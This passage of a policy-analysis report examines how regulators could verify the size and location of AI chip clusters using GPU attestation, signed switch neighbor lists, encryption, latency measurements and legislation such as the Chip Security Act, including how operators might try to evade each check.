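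The server could provide better evidence if its main processor verified each device itself. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the TDISP protocol does this for GPUs, while a companion protocol, IDE, protects the PCIe link against physical attacks. The processor and the device both have to support these protocols, and any PCIe switch between them has to let the protected traffic through. If the network card supported them too, attested software on the processor could sign a statement that a particular GPU and a particular card were in the same server.

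A cheaper method would be to link the reports cryptographically. The server's software could collect the GPUs' reports, hash them together with the verifier's random number, and give the result to the network card as the card's challenge. The card's signature would then cover the GPUs' reports. But an operator could still send reports from GPUs in another server, so this method works only if the verifier trusts the software that collects them.

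Confidential computing has also been a poor fit for large clusters. As of August 2025, NVIDIA's confidential modes were incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, data have to pass through the server's main memory, which is slower. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that NVIDIA may have to change how these modes restrict direct memory access anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

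The network cards are less of an obstacle. NVIDIA's recent cards already have the keys they need, but manufacturers would have to add the identity of the leaf switch to the cards' reports.

### Links that prove who is at the other end

A switch or card can make its list of neighbors more reliable by requiring each neighbor to prove its identity. The MACsec links in the patent application by Ward and colleagues are one way to do this. The application also describes tracing a packet's path through the network to check that the packet went only through approved devices.

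The verifier could require each list entry to come with a fresh signature from the neighbor. An altered switch could then no longer invent a link to an honest chip, because it couldn't produce the chip's signature. Disagreements would also be easier to settle. If server B's report contained a fresh signature from switch 2, but switch 2 didn't list server B, the verifier would conclude that switch 2 had omitted a real link.

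A neighboring device might not sign, but the unaltered device would then report an active port with an unidentified device on it, which is a reason to send an inspector. If both ends were altered, neither would report the link, so signatures don't help with links missing from both lists.

Signatures also don't prove that two devices share a cable. An operator could connect a small relay to the port that forwards the challenge to the expected neighbor elsewhere and returns the neighbor's genuine signature. If the two devices encrypt all their traffic with keys that the relay doesn't have, the relay can forward the traffic but can't read it or add to it.

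### Keys for approved members only

Encryption can also make a hidden cable useless, which may be easier than finding it. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In one version, all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through the guarantee processor. A modified network card could do this job for traffic to other servers.

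Before a group of chips starts working together, the guarantee processors set up the cluster as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using each device's unique identifier.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which its chip will send data.
3. It asks an outside authority to approve the list. The authority returns a certificate and the devices' public keys, and can also set limits on bandwidth or time.
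4. It generates a random key for encrypting its chip's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts that key separately for each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the key and can check that the authority has approved the sender.
7. They use the key to decrypt data from that sender.

The authority learns the size of the cluster from the declaration. If the operator secretly connects another chip, that chip receives only encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which the guarantee processors look up the public keys in a local table, so nobody outside has to approve the cluster. That version protects the data but doesn't give a regulator the number of chips involved.

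The weak point is a compromised member. Chips often send the same data to many others, so each sender uses the same key for all its recipients. A compromised recipient could therefore read everything from that sender, pass it to chips outside the cluster or send false data in the sender's name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of what they have sent. This would expose false data but wouldn't stop a compromised member from passing on real data.

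Some switches also reduce traffic by adding gradients together as they pass through the network. To do this with encrypted data, the switches would need keys and guarantee processors of their own. The computing load of encryption itself appears manageable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its PCIe traffic about 0.5 percent.

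Blackwell servers already have part of this system. As Asad and Grunseid explain, the GPU releases the keys for a confidential session only after its attestation evidence passes. However, the provider's fabric manager decides which GPUs belong to a partition, and in current systems customers can't attest that program. An outside authority would have to control the list of GPUs in each partition to limit cluster size.

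### Measuring speed and distance

A verifier can also check a link by measuring its speed. In Yin and Wang's tests of a B300 server, two GPUs in the same partition exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. A B300's network card can carry only about 100 gigabytes per second, so any pair of B300s that reaches 510 must be connected through NVLink.

A fast result in a speed test proves that a connection exists, but a slow result doesn't rule one out, because the operator can limit the speed during the test. The operator can also refuse to run it. Measurements are therefore good for confirming links that an operator has declared, but poor for finding links it wants to hide.

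Delays have the same limitation. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use them to check where a rented GPU is. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the GPU can be no farther away than

½ × round-trip time × ⅔ × speed of light.

A provider can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster. Timing measurements from 168 stations placed a B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center. Inside a data center, a round trip of one microsecond means that two devices are at most 100 meters apart, which may show that they are in the same building but not that they share a switch.

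Delays inside a chip can help show which chip is responding. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each part of a GPU took to reach different regions of memory. The pattern hardly changed during six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished two Blackwell GPUs with 100 percent accuracy. A relay that forwarded the test to a different GPU would return a different pattern. But the two GPUs were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They cite earlier research for that claim.

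The MRC design has 131,072 GPUs, which form about 8.6 billion pairs. Even if every GPU were tested with a new partner every second, testing every pair would take about 36 hours, during which the cluster could do no other work. Verifiers would therefore have to test a random sample of pairs.

### False alarms

Some disagreements have innocent causes. Until a firmware update fixed the fault, GPUs and NVSwitches in Hopper servers sometimes disappeared from the PCIe bus when the server lost and regained power, and only a restart brought them back. A program that counted the devices before the restart could find seven GPUs or three switches, just as it would if someone had removed one.

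Most hardware failures don't make the reports from a link's two ends disagree, though. When a cable breaks, both devices normally report an inactive port, and when a switch loses power, it sends no report and its neighbors report inactive ports. Disagreements are more likely when a link changes while the verifier is collecting reports. The MRC design has about a million links between cards and leaf switches. If each link failed and recovered once a year, about four would change each minute. A verifier who took a minute to collect the reports might therefore see several disputed links every time, even if no one was cheating.

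The simplest remedy is for the verifier to challenge both ends of the link again. A mismatch caused by timing should disappear, but one caused by an altered report will probably recur. The verifier should still record mismatches that disappear, because an operator might connect a hidden cable only between checks.

A newly signed but outdated port list can cause false alarms and missed links, so both devices need to read their ports again for each challenge.

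Repairs and name changes cause longer-lasting mismatches. If a technician replaces a network card, the leaf switch lists a card the verifier has never seen, and the GPU's server report names a different card than before. Operators could register replacement parts before installing them. Changing a server's name shouldn't matter if the verifier identifies devices by their keys. Tools such as the one in NVIDIA's *Topology Comparison* can already log every difference between a network and its planned layout. This would help honest operators find and explain these changes before the verifier asks.

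### When one company vouches for both ends

Two reports give more assurance than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose each device has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, the chance that both devices are compromised is 0.01 percent. If half of the compromises come from a shared flaw that affects both devices, the chance rises to about 0.5 percent, roughly 50 times as high.

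In an H100 server, NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the NVSwitches, and its certificate authority certifies both. In many clusters it also makes the network cards and the scale-out switches. IETF's description of its reference service shows approved firmware values for GPUs, network cards and switches in one list. Someone who stole NVIDIA's root keys, or persuaded the company to approve altered firmware, could falsify the reports at both ends of a link.

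Using another company's verification service doesn't necessarily help. When a customer asks Intel's service to attest only a GPU, the service can send the evidence to NVIDIA and copy NVIDIA's claims into a result signed by Intel, so NVIDIA still does the checking.

A cluster with NVIDIA network cards and Ethernet switches from Cisco or Arista would be better in this respect, because the two ends of each cable would have different manufacturers and certificate authorities. The operator would still control both devices and could try to attack each one. The problem is greater in Google's own data centers because Google both designs and operates the TPUs. A verifier that relied on Google's certificates would be trusting the company it was supposed to check.

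Petrie and Aarne suggest a way to depend less on the manufacturer. Each country or organization that monitors production would record the devices' public keys and publish its own list, and anyone could compare the lists. The monitors would then notice if a manufacturer added a fake device. They would still have to examine the hardware and firmware, because a device with a registered key can give false reports.

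## What each approach takes to install and protect

A verifier can collect signed identities from recent AI chips using existing software. To measure a cluster from its switches, the verifier needs signed lists of neighbors, which require new software and sometimes new equipment. In both cases the operator owns the devices, can open them and may move some out of the building.

### Equipment already in service

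NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence program tracks GPUs that customers already own. It monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and checks their integrity cryptographically, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are in authorized locations, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

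On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the program. Neoclouds are companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Listing chips and their rough locations would take little or no new hardware if the chips are H100s or newer. Older GPUs such as the A100 don't support the attestation that NVIDIA introduced with the H100, so a verifier would have to account for them another way. Measuring how much arithmetic each chip performs would require new firmware at least, and the guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne propose would be new hardware for every chip.

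With a software update, an Ethernet switch that has a TPM could probably sign its list of neighbors. But if the neighbors have to prove their identities with their own keys, the network cards at the other ends of the cables need an update too. In the eight-plane MRC design, that means new firmware for 131,072 cards and new software for 6,144 switches. Operators can distribute these updates automatically, but manufacturers have to write and test them first. Switches without a TPM or an equivalent chip need new hardware.

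### Replacing switches instead of chips

New hardware costs much less for switches than for chips. Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs, cost an estimated $9.3 billion, or $46,500 per GPU including the rest of the data center. At 21.3 GPUs per switch, that is about $1 million of investment per switch. If a new switch cost $100,000, replacing all of them would cost about a tenth of the original investment, or about a quarter in a design with nine GPUs per switch.

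An operator whose network has several planes could also replace the switches one plane at a time. With eight planes, the other seven should keep the cluster running at about seven eighths of its network bandwidth. In a single-plane network, removing a leaf switch disconnects every chip attached to it.

Another disadvantage of replacing chips is that the old ones still work. A verifier who persuades an operator to swap 100,000 GPUs for more secure models has to make sure the old GPUs don't end up in an undeclared cluster. Old switches are a smaller concern because they can't train anything by themselves.

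The saving in labor is smaller than the number of chips per switch suggests. Technicians and inspectors work on whole servers, not single chips. If they have to open every case, for example to install a part or apply a seal, these are the numbers of cases:

| Design | GPUs | Servers or compute trays | Switch cases | Servers or trays per switch case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC, eight planes | 131,072 | 32,768 | 6,144 | 5.3 |
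| DeepSeek, at capacity | 16,384 | 2,048 | 768 | 2.7 |
| GB200 racks, InfiniBand switches only | 9,216 | 2,304 | 1,040 | 2.2 |
| GB200 racks, with NVLink switch trays | 9,216 | 2,304 | 2,192 | 1.1 |

If each case takes an hour, one person working full time would need about 16 years for the servers in the MRC design and three for the switches. In the GB200 cluster, attesting both kinds of switches would take almost as many cases as attesting the chips.

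### Who would have to act

Chip attestation requires the chip's designer to provide the keys, firmware and reference values. A rule covering all major AI chips would involve NVIDIA, AMD, Google, AWS, Huawei and others, but most clusters use chips from only one of them.

An Ethernet fabric can involve more companies. Different ones may supply the chip that forwards data, the switch, its operating system, the network cards, and the software that controls the fabric. Most of them must cooperate to produce a signed list of neighbors. Some operators also run SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, and can build their own versions. A verifier would need to approve each version, since an operator could otherwise write one that leaves selected ports off the list.

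In an all-NVIDIA InfiniBand cluster, one company could do nearly all of this work, at the price of the common-vendor dependence already described.

Governments may also find chip designers easier to influence than switch makers. A US law can make exports of advanced chips conditional on a security feature, and buyers have few alternatives of similar quality. Manufacturers in several countries, including China, sell Ethernet switches, so an operator who disliked the attestation feature could probably buy a switch without it. The verifier would therefore have to require attesting switches in its agreement with the operator.

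### Keys and failed parts

NVIDIA installs each GPU's key at the factory, so a verifier who trusts NVIDIA doesn't have to install any keys. Switches with manufacturer-issued keys are similar, but if the fabric has switches from several manufacturers, the verifier has to maintain root certificates, reference values and lists of revoked keys for each manufacturer.

Repairs require more updates to a switch map than to a chip inventory. The inventory changes when someone replaces a GPU, but not when someone moves a cable. The map changes when someone moves a cable or replaces a switch, a network card or a whole server, so the verifier will often have to update it even if operators seldom replace switches.

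The verifier also needs to know what happened to the parts that technicians removed. A GPU returned for repair still has its key and can answer the verifier from wherever it goes next, which helps if the verifier is looking for it. But a broken GPU can't answer, so the operator needs proof from the manufacturer or an inspector that it isn't working elsewhere. A removed switch is simpler, because the verifier can stop accepting its reports and check that its replacement has the same cables.

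### Protecting devices from their owner

An owner who wants to falsify its devices' reports can work on them in private for months.

A GPU's design gives it some advantages against an owner who tries to fake its attestation. NVIDIA's attestation key for the H100 comes from a secret inside the chip, so an attacker has to extract that secret or find a flaw in the firmware. In a switch with a separate TPM, the processor sends its measurements to the TPM over wires on the circuit board. An owner who controls those wires could run altered software and send the TPM the measurements of approved software. The TPM would sign them, so the owner would not need to extract its key. A manufacturer can make this harder by putting the measuring and signing parts on one chip or by encrypting the connection between them.

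Inspectors could put a tamper-evident seal on the switch's case, but that wouldn't protect the cables outside it. They would also need to lock the cabinet, seal the connectors or watch the cables with cameras. Spine switches often have their own racks, which makes them easier to lock away. Leaf switches are usually close to the servers, and NVLink switch trays share racks with the GPUs, so technicians need frequent access to the same cabinets.

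Chip attestation doesn't depend on the cables staying in place, although the chip needs some way to reach the verifier. Whether seals on switches reduce the total work depends on how often technicians break them, because every repair behind a seal requires either a return visit from an inspector or a procedure the verifier trusts, such as recorded video.

### When a chip leaves the building

A chip keeps its identity when someone moves it. A switch's report lists only what is connected to that switch, so the verifier must know where the switch is to learn what is connected at a site.

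Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 1,000 GPUs and secretly sends 200 to China without ever installing them. The switches' reports would accurately show network cards for only 800 GPUs from the start. The verifier would notice the gap only by comparing the reports with sales records, and even then the switches wouldn't show where the missing GPUs went.

The company could also install all the servers and later remove some GPUs. If the network cards stayed in place, the switches' lists wouldn't change.

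With chip attestation, the verifier could ask all 1,000 GPUs to respond. A GPU that responded from China would reveal the smuggling directly. A smuggler would more likely keep the stolen GPUs off the internet, and 200 of the 1,000 would then fail to respond. The missing responses wouldn't prove that the chips are in China, but they would give investigators a list of serial numbers and a company to question.

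For a rule on cluster size, the advantage is reversed. All 1,000 GPUs could respond from the right town whether the operator used them as one cluster or ten. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one building from the next.

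A switch map can show which of those GPUs share a network, as long as the servers also report which GPUs they contain. It could also reduce the number of location checks. If inspectors know where a leaf switch is, and short copper cables connect it to its servers, the servers must be within a few meters of it.

### CSET's assessment of location checks

CSET compared ways to locate chips in order to enforce US export controls. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the comparison with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The scale of smuggling is uncertain, but by one estimate smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number of GPUs Fleet Intelligence was monitoring in November 2026.

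Feldgoise and colleagues considered five categories of methods:

- inspections in person
- inspections of chips that owners send in by mail
- inspections by video
- software for managing inventories
- geolocation, which can use satellites, the networks that a chip connects to, or the time signals take to reach trusted servers and return.

They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and the timing method, called ping-based location verification, met all four conditions. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results, and says pings have serious limitations.

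CSET rejected topology-based location (locating chips by the networks they connect to) because the method wasn't secure enough. Mapping a cluster with signed reports from its switches is a different task, so CSET's finding doesn't establish how well attested switches could measure cluster size.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a law on chip location. As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A draft from that July, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), offered several alternatives, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by an American company that it still controlled the chips, and pings to a trusted server using secure software or firmware. A company might therefore comply without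 any signed report from a chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions and criticizes them, while disclaiming any legal experience. If that version became law in December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism for exported chips | December 2027 |
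| Commerce requires reports when a mechanism can't rule out diversion, including evidence of tampering | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

Rehman objects that these deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, letting a company prepare. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a treaty later. It could also supply part of the chip inventory that a switch map needs.

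The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) attributes this account to *MIT Technology Review*. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

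Other evidence supports Foster's account. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that delay-based checks using only software are feasible and relatively cheap. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s. NVIDIA's new requirement for neoclouds is further evidence that approximate location checks are feasible. It doesn't settle whether they would withstand a determined smuggler, since most of the GPUs now in Fleet Intelligence belong to customers who chose to use it.

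Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that it can't be read as requiring kill switches or features that disable chips outside an approved area. That addresses the fear of deliberate disabling features, but a location feature with no disabling function can still contain a flaw. Software that signs a switch's neighbor list would carry a similar risk, and a flaw there could interrupt a whole cluster.

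By July 2026, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott supported the addition, removing the last obstacle among the lawmakers whose approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, the NDAA's final text had not been released and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

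Even if it passes, the act will do little to help measure clusters. The committee's version applies to chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, so it wouldn't cover a cluster in Texas whose chips never left the United States. It is also about whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, not which other chips it works with.

The rules and proposals on cluster size require little of switches either. The revoked US order and the draft treaty's definition of a cluster both refer to network speed, but only to decide which machines to count together. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the GPU could connect. Such a rule could require either that the chip not connect without a license or that the switch block unlicensed chips.

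### What the operator has to disclose

A signed response from a chip can reveal its identity, firmware and rough location. Because the identity is permanent, anyone who keeps the responses can follow a chip from one owner to the next. These records are useful for catching smugglers, but a competitor could also use them to learn how fast a company was expanding.

A switch map reveals more about the site than chip attestation does, but less about individual chips. It shows how many servers the operator has, how they are connected, which links are down and where cables lead to other buildings. The map would also be useful to an attacker. In a shared cloud, the partition settings can also show how many servers each customer rents.

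Either approach becomes much more intrusive if the verifier also wants to know how the chips are used. LLMPrism showed that traffic records can reveal how long each training step takes and how a developer has divided a model among its chips. Counters on the chips can reveal how much computation a developer used for a model, which the developer may consider a trade secret. A verifier who only needs to know the size of a cluster can leave out both the traffic records and the counters.

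Some rules can't work without information about customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for overseas data centers that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. If these are the points that US export rules already use, an H100 has about 15,800, and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A data center could exceed that limit by renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company, even if every chip were in its approved location and the switch map were complete. Only rental records and checks on customers' identities would show this.

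NVIDIA already collects some of that information. Faisal, citing *The Information*, reports that neoclouds must tell the company who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates GPUs to them. This gives sensitive data to a supplier with a commercial interest in it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, NVIDIA is appointing a compliance chief, but that person will still work for NVIDIA and will report to its chief executive and board.

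An operator could disclose less by keeping the detailed records on site. A program that both sides had approved could compare the signed lists and send the verifier only the numbers of connected chips, unexplained ports and devices that hadn't responded. The verifier wouldn't need the map if every port had an explanation. Otherwise, an inspector would have to learn where the unexplained ports were and follow their cables.
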